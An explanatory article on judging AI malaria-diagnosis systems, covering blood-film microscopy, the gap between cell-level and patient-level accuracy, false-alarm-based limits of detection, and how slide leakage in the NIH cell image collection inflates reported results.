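# AI Malaria Diagnostics: Judging Reported Accuracy Against Clinical Reliability

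## How malaria is diagnosed and what an accuracy figure measures

AI systems that detect malaria parasites in photographs of blood often label more than 95% of the single-cell images in public test collections correctly. In a field study in rural Sudan, a smartphone app of this kind gave the right answer for 74.1% of patients (Yu, Mohammed and colleagues, 2023, *Patient-level performance evaluation of a smartphone-based malaria diagnostic application*).

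Malaria is an infection with single-celled parasites of the genus *Plasmodium*. Mosquitoes carry the parasites from person to person, and the parasites multiply inside red blood cells. Four species cause most human infections: *P. falciparum*, which causes most of the deaths, and *P. vivax*, *P. malariae* and *P. ovale*. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that there were 287 million cases and 634,000 deaths in 2025, including 464,000 deaths among children under five, according to its summary of the *World malaria report 2026*, which allAfrica (2026) distributed.

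The first sign of malaria is usually fever, but even where the disease is common, most fevers have another cause. WHO has therefore advised clinicians since 2010 to confirm suspected malaria with a test before treating it, wherever a reliable test is available, according to its *Malaria Microscopy Quality Assurance Manual* (2016). A missed infection leaves a potentially fatal disease untreated, and WHO wants treatment to begin within 24 hours of the onset of fever. After a false positive, the clinician may stop looking for the real cause of the fever, the patient takes an unnecessary drug, and misuse of antimalarials helps parasites become resistant. Partial resistance to the main recommended treatment is now confirmed or suspected in ten African countries. Both errors also matter in screening donated blood. Among blood donors in Ghana, the app from the Sudanese study would have missed 11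 infections and caused 111 units of blood to be discarded needlessly, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of the National Library of Medicine (NLM) Screener Application*.

### From a drop of blood to a result

Microscopy accounted for roughly half of the malaria tests performed worldwide in 2018. A health worker pricks the patient's finger and usually prepares two blood films side by side on a glass slide. In an eleven-country study, *Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO* (Das, Vongpromek and colleagues, 2022), staff made the thick film by spreading 6 microlitres (µL, millionths of a litre) of blood into a disc 12 mm across. They made the thin film by smearing 2 to 3 µL along the glass so that the cells lay in a single layer towards the far edge. They then left both films for 40 to 50 minutes in dilute Giemsa, a dye that colours the nuclei of parasites and white blood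 cells, and let them dry.

The two films look different under the microscope. Technicians fix the thin film with alcohol before staining, which keeps the red cells whole. They leave the thick film unfixed, so its red cells burst in the watery stain, leaving a layer of white cells, debris and any parasites at various depths.

Microscopists use the thick film to determine whether parasites are present. WHO's *Microscopy Examination of Thick and Thin Blood Films for Identification of Malaria* (2016) requires them to read at least 100 fields at high magnification before reporting that there are none (a field is the circle visible at one position of the slide). If they find a parasite, they read another 100 fields in case a second species is present. They then identify the species on the thin film, which shows the shape of the parasite and of the red cell around it.

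Microscopists divide the work this way because a thick film shows much more blood per field than a thin one. A good thick film shows 15 to 20 white cells per field, so 100 fields contain 1,500 to 2,000. Microscopists conventionally assume 8,000 white cells per microlitre, so those fields hold about 0.2 µL of blood. If the patient has 100 parasites per microlitre, the fields should contain about 20, though fewer in practice because parasites wash off during staining. On a thin film, the same infection would show one parasite per 50,000 red cells, and a microscopist who examined 10,000 red cells would find none about four times in five.

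That number of parasites per microlitre (p/µL) is the parasite density. Microscopists estimate it by counting parasites and white cells together:

density = (parasites counted ÷ white cells counted) × 8,000

Forty parasites counted against 500 white cells give a density of 640 p/µL, assuming the patient has 8,000 white cells per microlitre of blood. If the patient actually has 4,000, the estimate is twice the true density. Clinicians use density to judge how serious an infection is and whether a drug is working. It varies enormously between patients. Das and colleagues' study included 102 infected patients below 200 p/µL and 29 above 200,000.

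Rapid diagnostic tests have replaced microscopy in many clinics. They are small strips that react to a parasite protein in a drop of blood, and they need neither a microscope nor much training. However, they miss more light infections than microscopy does and do not measure parasite density, and most can only tell *P. falciparum* from the other species. The most common tests detect a protein called HRP2, but some parasites have lost the gene for it. When WHO (2026) approved three new tests that detect a different protein, it reported that HRP2 tests had missed up to 80% of cases in countries in the Horn of Africa. WHO advises countries to change tests once gene loss causes them to miss more than 5% of cases.

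PCR (polymerase chain reaction) is a laboratory method that copies parasite DNA until there is enough to detect, and it finds infections with too few parasites for a microscopist to see. In Sudan, Yu and colleagues extracted DNA from dried spots of each patient's blood. A village clinic can seldom run PCR while the patient waits, so it is used mostly in research and to check other tests.

### Inside an AI reader

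A complete AI reader does the microscopist's job in six steps. It captures images of the film, finds objects that might be parasites, classifies each one, counts those classified as parasites, compares the count with a threshold and reports a result for the patient.

*Performance of a fully‐automated system on a WHO malaria microscopy evaluation slide* (Horning, Delahunt and colleagues, 2021) describes the EasyScan GO, an automated microscope made by Motic that both photographs blood films and looks for parasites in them. For the thick film, the device photographs a grid of 400 fields, each at five focal depths half a micrometre apart, because a parasite that is sharp at one depth may be blurred at another. Conventional image processing then picks out every object that might be a parasite. A fast classifier discards those that clearly are not, such as specks of dirt and clots of stain, and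 a convolutional neural network (a type of AI model suited to images) scores small pictures of the rest.

The last three steps turn these scores into a diagnosis. The software counts the suspected parasites relative to the white cells and calls the patient positive if the count exceeds a fixed noise threshold. The threshold is needed because the network makes mistakes on every film and often takes a few objects in uninfected blood for parasites. If the threshold is too low, uninfected patients get treated for malaria, and if it is too high, the software misses light infections. Before any slide was read in the eleven-country study, the developers chose thresholds that had given 90% specificity on slides from other sites. The EasyScan GO compares a count with its threshold, but Malaria Screener, the app in the Sudanese study, originally used the average score of all the candidates in all the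 images of a film.

Most machine-learning papers on malaria stop at the third step, the classification of single objects. In *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis*, Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning (2022) criticize the field for reporting scores for objects when clinicians need scores for patients. Many of the systems also start late in the chain, because the public cell-image collections consist of red cells already cut out of photographs of thin films. A model trained and tested on these images never has to find a cell or cope with a badly stained slide. Recognizing a parasite is still difficult in itself, and developers can use object scores to check quickly whether one version of a classifier improves on the last. Delahunt and colleagues accept the scores for that purpose but not as evidence of clinical performance.

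### Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy

Researchers compare a system's result for each patient with that of a reference standard, the method they take as correct, which is usually expert microscopy or PCR. The reference standard may only approximate the truth. The following table shows an invented study of 200 patients with fever, 40 of them infected according to the reference standard.

| Patients, by the reference standard | Number | AI result positive | AI result negative |
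|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, below 200 p/µL | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Infected, 200 to 2,000 p/µL | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Infected, above 2,000 p/µL | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Uninfected | 160 | 16 | 144 |
| All | 200 | 50 | 150 |

Sensitivity is the share of infected patients the system classifies as positive, here 34 of 40, or 85%. Specificity is the share of uninfected patients it classifies as negative, 144 of 160, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all patients it classifies correctly, 178 of 200, or 89%.

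Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of infected and uninfected patients among those tested. In this invented study four patients in five are uninfected, so accuracy mostly reflects specificity. A system that labelled every patient negative would be 80% accurate, with a sensitivity of zero. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the sensitivity and specificity. A clinician interpreting a positive result will also want the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are true infections. In the table it is 34 of 50, or 68%, so nearly a third of the patients who test positive do not have malaria.

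The upper rows show why a single sensitivity figure can also mislead. The invented system finds every heavy infection but only half of those below 200 p/µL. Its limit of detection, the lowest density at which it reliably tells infected from uninfected blood, must therefore be above that range. Delahunt and colleagues say clinical use requires a limit of about 100 p/µL, which the system does not come close to meeting despite its 89% accuracy.

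The limit depends partly on how much blood the images contain. A film with 50 parasites per µL has on average five parasites in each 0.1 µL. If parasites are scattered at random, the chance that 0.1 µL contains none is under 1%, and the chance that it contains fewer than two is about 4%. With a tenth of that blood, the images would more often than not contain no parasites, and even a perfect classifier would miss the infection. The limit also depends on noise. A threshold that keeps false alarms down may require many more suspected parasites than one or two, and images of a light infection won't contain that many.

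Mistakes in the reference standard also affect every number in the table. If three of the 16 apparent false alarms were light infections that the microscopist missed and the AI system caught, the study would still count them as the system's errors. Only a more sensitive reference, such as PCR, would reveal that they were real infections.

### The WHO competence levels

Developers often report their results as a WHO competence level, a grade from 1 (expert) to 4 that WHO devised for human microscopists. Candidates examine a standard set of slides, with ten minutes for each. The detection part traditionally had 20 negative slides and 20 positive ones, all of the positives with low densities of 80 to 200 p/µL. The 2016 manual raised the number of positives to 22, of which ten show *P. falciparum* alone, four show a mixture of two species and eight show other species. Level 1 for detection requires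 at least 90% of slides correct, level 2 requires 80% and level 3 requires 70%, which on the current set means 38, 34 and 30 slides out of 42. Anyone below that is at level 4. A candidate who called every slide negative would score 48%.

The examination also tests species identification and parasite counting. The cut-offs for species identification are the same 90%, 80% and 70%. Counting is tested on a separate set of *P. falciparum* slides. An estimate is acceptable if it falls within 25% of the reference density, and level 1 requires acceptable estimates on half of the slides. A candidate's overall level is the lowest of the three grades. WHO certifies only those at levels 1 and 2, and it asks programmes to consider carefully whether a level 4 microscopist should test for malaria unsupervised.

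The standard set is also a demanding test for AI systems if the slides match the template. Horning and colleagues ran the EasyScan GO on a set from a WHO slide bank, where 12 level 1 microscopists had validated the slides and PCR had confirmed the species. The device was right on 33 of 35 slides for detection (94.3%, level 1), 29 of 35 for species (82.9%, level 2) and 10 of 20 for counting (50%, level 1), which made it level 2 overall. But the detection test was easier than the template intends, because it had only 15 positive slides, and the eight with other or mixed species ranged from 164 to 10,184 p/µL, most of them above 1,000.

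Researchers also apply the examination's cut-offs to results from clinic patients, as Yu and colleagues did when they placed their 74.1% at level 3. This gives readers a familiar scale, and a result below 70% is poor on any set of patients. But the levels mean much less when the infections are heavier than those in the examination. A patient with 20,000 p/µL has at least 100 times the parasite density of any positive slide used to grade microscopists on detection.

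## Check whether the figure counts cells or patients

The WHO examination is scored by slide, which amounts to scoring by patient, while a study that tests a classifier on images of single cells is scored by cell. The two scores can differ greatly because nearly all red cells are uninfected, even in a patient with malaria.

### One infected cell in 50,000

At 100 parasites per microliter of blood, the limit of detection that clinics need, one red cell in 50,000 contains a parasite. Delahunt and colleagues base much of their argument against cell-level scores on this ratio.

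Suppose a classifier never misses a parasite and has a cell-level specificity of 99%, so it wrongly flags one uninfected cell in 100. In 250,000 red cells from a patient with 100 p/µL, it would flag about 5 parasites and about 2,500 uninfected cells. In 250,000 cells from a healthy person, it would also flag about 2,500. Chance alone moves this count up or down by about 50 from one film to the next, so nobody could tell the two people apart by their totals. The cell-level specificity would have to be 99.998% for false alarms not to outnumber parasites.

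Test collections in which half the cells are infected hide this problem. Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization*, used 27,558 cell images from a public US National Institutes of Health collection, split evenly between infected and uninfected. At the usual decision threshold, the deeper of their two networks had a cell-level specificity of 98.4% and missed 177 of the 2,067 infected cells in the test set. Lowering the threshold cut the misses to 61 and the specificity to 91.6%. They argue that checking an extra false alarm does less harm than missing an infected cell.

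In 250,000 cells from a patient with 100 parasites/µL, the lower threshold would detect on average 0.3 more parasites and raise the number of false alarms from about 4,100 to about 20,900. The trade-off looks favorable on the balanced test set.

Accuracy can rise while a classifier gets worse at finding parasites. *Deep Learning for Smartphone-Based Malaria Parasite Detection in Thick Blood Smears* (Yang, Poostchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a phone app from the US National Library of Medicine that picks out the 500 darkest spots in each thick-film image and uses a network to sort them into parasites and background. On a balanced set of spots, the network was 93.5% accurate. On 187,500 spots from 30 other patients, of which 7% were parasites, accuracy rose to 97.3%. But the network's sensitivity to parasites fell from 92.6% to 82.7%, and the share of flagged spots that were really parasites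 fell from 94% to 79%. Some of the change may come from the patients rather than the mix of spots. Still, a program that called every spot background would have been 93% accurate on the second set, so 97.3% is much less impressive than it looks.

### AUC, precision and pooled parasites

Many papers report an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A classifier gives every object a score. For each possible score threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of parasites the classifier finds against the share of other objects it wrongly flags. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen parasite scores higher than a randomly chosen object that isn't a parasite. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

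An AUC of 0.999 therefore means that, on average, one uninfected cell in 1,000 outscores a given parasite. At 100 p/µL there are 50,000 uninfected cells for every parasite, so about 50 of them outscore it. Each false alarm adds as much to the patient's total as a parasite does. Delahunt and colleagues use this example to show that diagnosis can be hopeless even when the AUC is nearly perfect.

They suggest looking only at the left edge of the curve. With 20 other objects per parasite, false alarms outnumber the parasites present everywhere except in the leftmost twentieth of the plot, so stretching that strip to full width gives a more accurate picture. With 50,000 other objects per parasite, the strip would be 0.002 mm wide on a 10 cm plot.

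AUC also depends on which objects the researchers count as negatives. On a thick film, these "distractors" might be only the specks that closely resemble parasites, or every dark blob, or every pixel. If a film had 1,000 difficult distractors and a typical parasite outscored 900 of them, the AUC would be 0.90. Adding 9,000 pale smudges that no classifier would mistake for a parasite would raise it to 0.99, because a typical parasite would then outscore 9,900 of 10,000 distractors. Adding 99,000 smudges instead would raise it to 0.999. Cell-level specificity also improves, since 50 false alarms among 1,000 distractors give 95%, while the same 50 among 10,000 give 99.5%. The classifier and the number of false alarms per microlitre of blood stay the same throughout.

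Easy negatives also make poor training data. When Yang and colleagues trained their network on random background patches instead of dark spots that resemble parasites, its accuracy on the 30 patients fell below 75%.

A high AUC is more impressive when the distractors are difficult, but the system can still raise many false alarms. Delahunt, Jaiswal and colleagues (2019), in *Fully-automated patient-level malaria assessment on field-prepared thin blood film microscopy images*, trained networks on slides from clinics on four continents. They calculated an AUC of 0.99 using only the objects that had passed two cruder filters. At the setting they would use for diagnosis, the system still averaged 1,600 false alarms per microlitre, or 16 for each real parasite at a density of 100 parasites per microlitre. They roughly estimated 5,000 to 70,000 false alarms per microlitre for five earlier systems,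 even though the developers of those systems had used clean slides prepared in-house. The team intended its thin-film system for identifying species and counting heavy infections, and left diagnosis to a companion system for thick films.

Precision, the share of flagged objects that are really parasites, takes false alarms into account but depends on how heavily infected the patients are. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (2026) uses it as the primary measure because of the clinical consequences of false positives. Suppose software finds every parasite and also raises 100 false alarms per microlitre. In a patient with 10,000 p/µL, its precision is 10,000 out of 10,100, or 0.99. In a patient with 100 p/µL, it is 100 out of 200, or 0.5. A reported precision of 0.99 from heavily infected patients does not reveal this drop. The F1 score,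 another common measure, averages precision with sensitivity for parasites and has the same weakness.

Pooling parasites from many patients also distorts the figure, because heavily infected patients supply most of them. Delahunt and colleagues give an example of four patients, one with 50,000 p/µL and three with 300 each. Software that finds almost all the parasites in the first patient and none in the others has found 98% of the parasites but diagnosed 25% of the patients. They consider this realistic, because slides vary so much in stain and quality that software can do well on one and fail on the next.

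A paper that describes its evaluation as "patient-level" may still report accuracy on cells, because researchers also use the term for the way they split the data. Yang, Quizon and colleagues, in *Cascading YOLO*, describe their work as the first patient-level evaluation of software that detects *P. vivax*. They kept each patient's images together when they split the data, but their headline result, a mean average precision of 79%, measures how well the software finds individual parasites. All 171 patients were infected, so the study could not show how often healthy people would test positive. The researchers warn that good performance on cells does not ensure good performance on patients.

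The 2019 phone-app study also compared totals for each patient, and the app's parasite counts for the 30 patients had a correlation of 0.99 with an expert's. But the number of parasites per patient in the whole collection ranged from 8 to 3,130, and with such a range a few heavy infections almost guarantee a high correlation, however badly the software does on light ones. About 2,900 of the app's detections were false alarms, or 96 per patient. The app might well report a similar number for an uninfected person, far more than the 8 parasites in the lightest infection, but nobody could check this because all 150 patients had malaria.

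### False alarms per microlitre and the limit of detection

Readers should ask instead for two measurements, each calculated separately for every patient. The first is the number of false alarms per microlitre of blood. Researchers should measure it only in uninfected patients, because in an infected patient a real parasite that the annotator missed would count as a false alarm. The second is sensitivity, the share of parasites that the software finds in each infected patient. Delahunt and colleagues call the set of false-alarm rates F and the set of sensitivities S. They write μ for the mean of a set and σ for its standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ.

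With these numbers a developer can set the decision threshold T, the count per microlitre at which the software calls a patient positive:

T = μ(F) + 1.65σ(F)

If false-alarm rates are normally distributed, 95% of uninfected patients have a rate below this value, so the patient-level specificity is 95%.

The limit of detection follows from asking which infected patients are hardest to catch at that threshold. They are the ones with unusually clean films. A dirty film from an infected patient may reach the threshold on false alarms alone, but on a clean one the parasites have to make up nearly the whole count. Take a film cleaner than 95% of others, with μ(F) − 1.65σ(F) false alarms per microlitre, and call the patient's parasite density L. The software finds on average μ(S) × L parasites per microlitre. For the total just to reach the threshold,

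μ(S) × L + μ(F) − 1.65σ(F) = μ(F) + 1.65σ(F)

The mean false-alarm rate cancels, and the estimated limit of detection is

L = 3.3σ(F) / μ(S)

Suppose the software finds 70% of parasites on average, and its false alarms average 100 per microlitre with a standard deviation of 40. The threshold is then 100 + 66 = 166 per microlitre. A clean film has 34 false alarms per microlitre, so the software must find 132 parasites per microlitre to reach the threshold. Since it finds only 70% of them, the patient must have 132 ÷ 0.7, or about 189 p/µL, nearly twice the density clinics need the software to detect. On a film with the average number of false alarms, 94 p/µL would be enough, so the software would catch about half of infected patients at that density.

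A steady background of false alarms does not raise the detection limit, because the mean cancels. The software could average 1,000 false alarms per microlitre and have the same limit, provided every film had nearly the same number. In practice, systems with a high average also tend to have a wide spread. Reducing the spread is more promising than raising sensitivity, since software that found every parasite would still have a limit of 132 p/µL in this example. To reach 100 p/µL at 70% sensitivity, a developer would have to cut σ(F) from 40 to about 21.

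The formula also shows how a lenient cell-level threshold can make a system miss more patients. Software of this kind has two thresholds, one for the score at which an object counts as a parasite and one for the number of such objects that makes a patient positive. Delahunt and colleagues advise developers to try a range of score thresholds on patients they have set aside, work out F, S and T for each, and keep the threshold with the lowest L. Dehbi and colleagues chose theirs by a measure that gives extra weight to missed cells, which raised cell-level sensitivity from 91.4% to 97.1% but multiplied false alarms by five. If the spread in false alarms between patients grew in proportion, a system that counted those cells would have a limit of detection nearly five times as high and would miss more patients.

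A developer can also accept a lower specificity. At 90%, the multiplier in the threshold is 1.28 instead of 1.65. In the worked example, the threshold drops to 151 and the limit to 167 p/µL, but one uninfected patient in ten tests positive instead of one in twenty.

Delahunt and colleagues found that software with a lower estimated limit did consistently better on lightly infected patients in held-out sets and field trials, but that the estimate was slightly optimistic. One reason is that the formula gives every patient the average sensitivity. They suggest a stricter version that subtracts some multiple of σ(S) from μ(S). If the standard deviation in the example is 0.15, subtracting it once raises L from 189 to 240 p/µL. Sensitivity also depends on species. The large mature forms of *P. falciparum* leave the circulating blood, so films mostly show its small young forms, which are harder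 to distinguish from specks. A limit measured on a mixture of species may therefore be too low for *P. falciparum*, the deadliest one.

The estimate is convenient because it needs no lightly infected patients, who are hard to recruit in sufficient numbers. Researchers can measure sensitivity for parasites on heavy infections and false alarms on healthy people. Alternatively, they can test the detection limit directly. In *An Automated Microscopic Malaria Parasite Detection System Using Digital Image Analysis*, researchers diluted cultured parasites to a series of densities and measured ten samples of each. Their system detected 95% of samples at 0.00066% of red cells infected, or about 33 p/µL. It raised no false alarms in 30 blank samples from healthy volunteers, so a single flagged cell was enough for a positive result. Films from a busy clinic would be a harder test because of dirt and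 uneven stain.

#### When false alarms do not follow a bell curve

The threshold and the limit both assume that false-alarm rates are normally distributed. Delahunt and colleagues say that this is often untrue: most films have few false alarms and a handful have a great many. Their correction uses the median in place of the mean and measures the spread separately on each side. To get the right-hand spread, σR, the developer keeps only the patients above the median, adds a mirror image of them below it and takes the standard deviation of the result. The left-hand spread, σL, comes from the patients below the median in the same way. The formulas become

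T = median(F) + 1.65σR(F)

L = 1.65(σL(F) + σR(F)) / μ(S)

With a median of 80, a left-hand spread of 20 and a right-hand spread of 70, the threshold is about 196 and the limit, again at 70% sensitivity, is 212 p/µL. A developer can also avoid assuming a shape for the distribution by ranking the uninfected patients by count and setting the threshold at the 95th percentile, or by plotting their counts and choosing a threshold by eye. Choosing by eye is slow but can work best in the field, because false-alarm rates vary between clinics.

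The same difficulty arises with human readers. In *Limit of blank and limit of detection of Plasmodium falciparum*, a study of routine microscopy in Central Africa, microscopists made 160 readings of parasite-free slides. The results were not normally distributed, so the researchers ranked them to find the 95th percentile, which was 0 parasites/µL. Four readings were above zero with the local counting method, and two with WHO's. Readers like these record almost no false parasites, so their detection limit depends mostly on how much blood they examine.

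### How much blood the images must contain

No reader can find a parasite that isn't in the blood examined. If parasites are scattered at random, the number in a given volume follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. The probability that a volume V contains none at all, in a patient with density P, is

probability of no parasites = e^(−P × V)

The table applies this to two densities. It assumes 5 million red cells and 8,000 white cells per microlitre.

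| Blood examined | Red cells (thin film) | White cells (thick film) | No parasites at 100 p/µL | No parasites at 50 p/µL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 µL | 50,000 | 80 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.025 µL | 125,000 | 200 | 8% | 29% |
| 0.05 µL | 250,000 | 400 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 0.1 µL | 500,000 | 800 | under 0.01% | 0.7% |

Delahunt and colleagues conclude that software needs to examine at least 0.05 µL of blood to reach a detection limit of 100 p/µL. Expert microscopists routinely detect about 50 p/µL, and matching them takes about 0.1 µL. That volume is easy to examine on a thick film, but on a thin film it means finding half a million red cells that lie flat and separate, and much of a thin film is unusable. Many machine-learning papers nevertheless try to diagnose malaria from thin films. The miLab, a Korean device that prepares and reads thin films, examines about 200,000 red cells, according to Delahunt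 and colleagues. That is 0.04 µL, so about 2% of patients with 100 p/µL would have no parasite in the cells examined. All 27,558 cells in the public collection that Dehbi and colleagues used would amount to less than 0.006 µL. More than half of samples that size from patients with 100 p/µL would contain no parasites.

A paper should therefore state the volume of blood examined. The number of fields is a poor substitute, because films differ in thickness. *A comparison of the sensitivities of detection of Plasmodium falciparum gametocytes* reports a measured average of 0.16 µL of blood in 100 thick-film fields, and cites other studies that put it at 0.28 to 1 µL. Laboratories often can't supply this information either. Only 27% of the Dutch clinical laboratories surveyed in *Malaria diagnosis in a malaria non-endemic high-resource country* reported enough about their thick films for the researchers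 to calculate a theoretical limit of detection.

The Poisson limit also means that two faultless readers will sometimes disagree. *Assessing agreement between malaria slide density readings* shows that they disagree half the time when each reads a volume equal to 0.693 divided by the parasite density. At 50 p/µL, that is 0.014 µL, or about 110 white cells. Software and a microscopist can therefore disagree on a light infection without either making a mistake.

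Software can scan more blood than a tired technician, and the extra blood also makes the false-alarm rate vary less by chance. At an average of 100 false alarms per microlitre, images covering 0.1 µL of blood contain about 10, give or take 3, so chance alone contributes a standard deviation of about 32 per microlitre to σ(F). With 0.4 µL, that contribution falls to about 16. Scanning more blood does not remove the differences between clean and dirty films, though, so the limit of detection stops improving once those differences dominate σ(F).

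Some researchers have tried to get around the Poisson limit by looking for signs of infection in cells that appear uninfected. In *Detection of malaria infection from parasite-free blood smears*, networks examined thin films with no visible parasites to identify patients who had tested positive by a sensitive form of PCR. The best network reached a sensitivity of 67.2% and a specificity of 56.7%. This is better than guessing and suggests that light infections alter red cells detectably, but it is far from accurate enough for a usable test.

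### Where cell-level figures are useful

Researchers have objected to cell-level scores since at least 2017, when Mehanian, Jaiswal and colleagues argued for patient-level measures in *Computer-Automated Malaria Diagnosis and Quantitation Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. Delahunt and colleagues say the old scores persist because reviewers expect comparisons with earlier papers, so researchers reuse those papers' measures. Delahunt, Jaiswal and colleagues add that some teams have too little data to report patient-level results.

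During development, a higher AUC or precision on a fixed set of images is usually a good sign that a network has improved. The 2026 study of white blood cells makes a fair comparison because its two detectors differ only in whether their training images had white cells labelled. Such comparisons fail when the two versions are tested on different distractors. Delahunt and colleagues recommend a variant of the ROC curve, the free ROC, which plots the share of parasites found against false alarms per microlitre. Adding easy distractors cannot improve it. Even a false-alarm rate pooled over a few patients is informative when it is high enough. A system with 5,000 false alarms per microlitre is plainly not ready to find infections of 100 parasites per microlitre.

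Cell-level scores also matter more when a person checks what the software flags. *AI-Supported Digital Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories*, a scoping review, cites a malaria study in which human checking raised specificity by 29.5% and reduced sensitivity by only 0.9%. An AUC of 0.999 may be adequate for this purpose, because in 250,000 red cells, about 250 uninfected ones would on average score higher than a given parasite, and a technician can look through a few hundred small pictures in minutes. Dehbi and colleagues' preference for false alarms over misses makes most sense in this setting, but their lower threshold would flag about 20,900 cells, which would take nearly six hours to check at one per second. A paper that relies on human review should therefore report how many objects per patient the reviewer has to examine and how accurate the diagnosis was after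 the review.

Finally, cell-level sensitivity is close to the right measure for counting parasites in heavy infections, for instance to see how fast a drug is clearing them. Delahunt, Jaiswal and colleagues show that the typical relative error in a density estimate, leaving aside sampling luck and errors in counting blood cells, is roughly

σ(S)/μ(S) + σ(F)/(μ(S) × P)

The second term, which comes from false alarms, shrinks as the density P rises. For their thin-film system, the sum was 0.13 + 6,000/P. At 60,000 p/µL that is an error of 23%, more than half of it from differences between patients in the share of parasites the system finds. At 1,000 p/µL, false alarms alone would produce an error six times the density. The system's median error was 18% on 24 held-out slides, measured against careful in-house counts. On 81 slides from ten clinics, it was 31% against the clinics' own counts,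 which are themselves unreliable.

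## Check whether the same patients appear in training and test

A cell-level figure also depends on how the developers divided their images between training and testing. If cells from the same patient are in both sets, the test is easier than classifying cells from a new patient. The problem is common in malaria research because many teams randomly divide the same public collection of 27,558 cell images, which Dehbi and colleagues also used to test their networks.

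### The NIH cell images

Researchers at the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) built the collection while developing the Malaria Screener app. *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks as feature extractors toward improved malaria parasite detection* (Rajaraman, Antani and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team used a smartphone attached to a microscope to photograph thin blood films from 150 patients with *P. falciparum* and 50 healthy people. All 200 people came from Chittagong Medical College Hospital in Bangladesh. An expert slide reader in Bangkok marked the cells, and a program then traced the outline of each red cell and cut it out.

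The infected half of the collection comes from the 150 patients, but the uninfected half comes from all 200 people. Each person has one slide, so "same slide" and "same patient" mean the same thing here. Each slide has an average of 138 images.

The images are popular because a developer can download labelled, balanced, ready-cut cells, about 340 megabytes in all, and start training at once. *Automated Malaria Ring Form Classification in Blood Smear Images* notes that the copy on Kaggle, a data-science website, keeps infected and uninfected cells in separate folders, so the folder name serves as the label. Newcomers also choose them to compare their results with earlier ones. The scoping review *Deep learning applications in parasite microscopy* lists a dozen models tested on the images, with accuracies of up to 99.67%.

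Some of the convenient copies don't record which patient each cell came from. The version in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, is a single undivided set in which each entry has only a picture and a label, so a developer who starts from it can't group cells by patient.

Random division is therefore common. Dehbi and colleagues assigned 70% of the images to training, 15% to validation (comparing versions of a network and choosing settings) and 15% to testing, without grouping them by patient. At the usual threshold, their deeper network labelled about 95% of the test cells correctly. In *Intelligent diagnostic model for malaria parasite detection and classification*, Madhu, Mohamed and colleagues (2023) tried five divisions, holding out 10% to 50% of the images, and gave the number of images in each, not the number of patients.

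### How a network can profit from a familiar slide

With a random 70/15/15 split of images, a slide with 138 images contributes about 97 to the training set and 21 to the test set. The chance that none of its images end up in training is practically zero. Kunwar and Dangol (2026) checked a split of this kind in *Towards Transparent Diagnostics* and found all 200 patients in both the training and test sets.

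Cells from one slide look alike in ways unrelated to malaria, because they were stained with the same batch of stain and photographed by phone under much the same light and focus. One slide may be bluer than the rest and another slightly blurred. During training, a network learns to use whatever helps it predict the labels, which can include the look of a slide. Every cell from the 50 healthy people is uninfected, so a network that recognizes one of their slides by its tint can label the cells correctly without looking for parasites.

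A network can also learn how parasites, and the specks of stain that resemble them, look on a particular slide. Training on 97 cells from that slide then helps it classify the other 21 in the test, but would not help with a new patient whose slide was stained on another day. Researchers infer this problem, called slide leakage, from the drop in accuracy when no slide has cells in both training and test. Rajaraman and colleagues attributed the drop in their results to differences in stain between patients.

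### Eight networks under two kinds of split

Hou, He and colleagues (2026), in *MalariaNet*, measured the drop for eight networks. One was their own, MalariaNet, which has only 21,000 parameters (numbers adjusted in training) so that it can run on a microcontroller chip costing under $10. They had first evaluated it with a random split. For the published paper, they trained all eight with both a random split and a slide-disjoint one, which used about 140 slides for training, 30 for validation and 30 for testing. They repeated the work with three random seeds, each producing a different draw of slides.

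| Network | Parameters | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, slide-disjoint split (± standard deviation) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 96.15% | 95.90% ± 1.19 | 0.25 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.2 million | 96.90% | 96.51% ± 0.51 | 0.39 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 million | 97.22% | 96.75% ± 0.60 | 0.47 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 1.5 million | 97.37% | 96.13% ± 0.80 | 1.24 |
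| ShuffleNetV2 | 340,000 | 97.58% | 96.56% ± 0.36 | 1.02 |
| Tiny-MobileNetV2 | 89,000 | 96.69% | 95.83% ± 0.71 | 0.86 |
| SingleStream | 8,000 | 96.28% | 95.37% ± 1.16 | 0.91 |
| MalariaNet | 21,000 | 97.06% | 95.61% ± 1.02 | 1.45 |

All eight networks did worse on unfamiliar slides, but for four of them the drop was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. MalariaNet's drop was larger than its standard deviation, but three runs per split are too few to rule out chance. A rough 95% interval for its drop is −0.7 to 3.6 points, which includes zero.

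Hou and colleagues therefore rely on the direction of the change instead of its size. If the eight results were independent, all eight would be drops by chance only once in 256 times. But the networks shared the same images and test slides, so an unlucky draw of difficult slides would have lowered every result. The researchers recognize this and give no p-value. Losing the benefit of familiar slides may also not explain the whole drop, because the networks saw less variety in training. A random split lets a network learn from all 200 slides, while a slide-disjoint split lets it learn from only 140.

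The three large networks, already trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, had the smallest drops. Hou and colleagues retrained them from scratch to test whether the earlier training was the reason. The drop grew from 0.25 to 0.75 points for ResNet-18 and from 0.39 to 0.97 for MobileNetV2, but only from 0.47 to 0.56 for EfficientNet-B0. Earlier training on other images seems to reduce the effect in some networks but not in all.

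### Improvements that disappeared

A difference of about one percentage point in accuracy matters little to a clinic, but many papers claim gains of about that size for a new design. Under the random split, MalariaNet ranked fourth of the eight models and seemed to match MobileNetV2, which has 100 times as many parameters. Under the slide-disjoint split, MalariaNet ranked seventh, almost a point behind MobileNetV2, while ResNet-18 rose from last to fifth.

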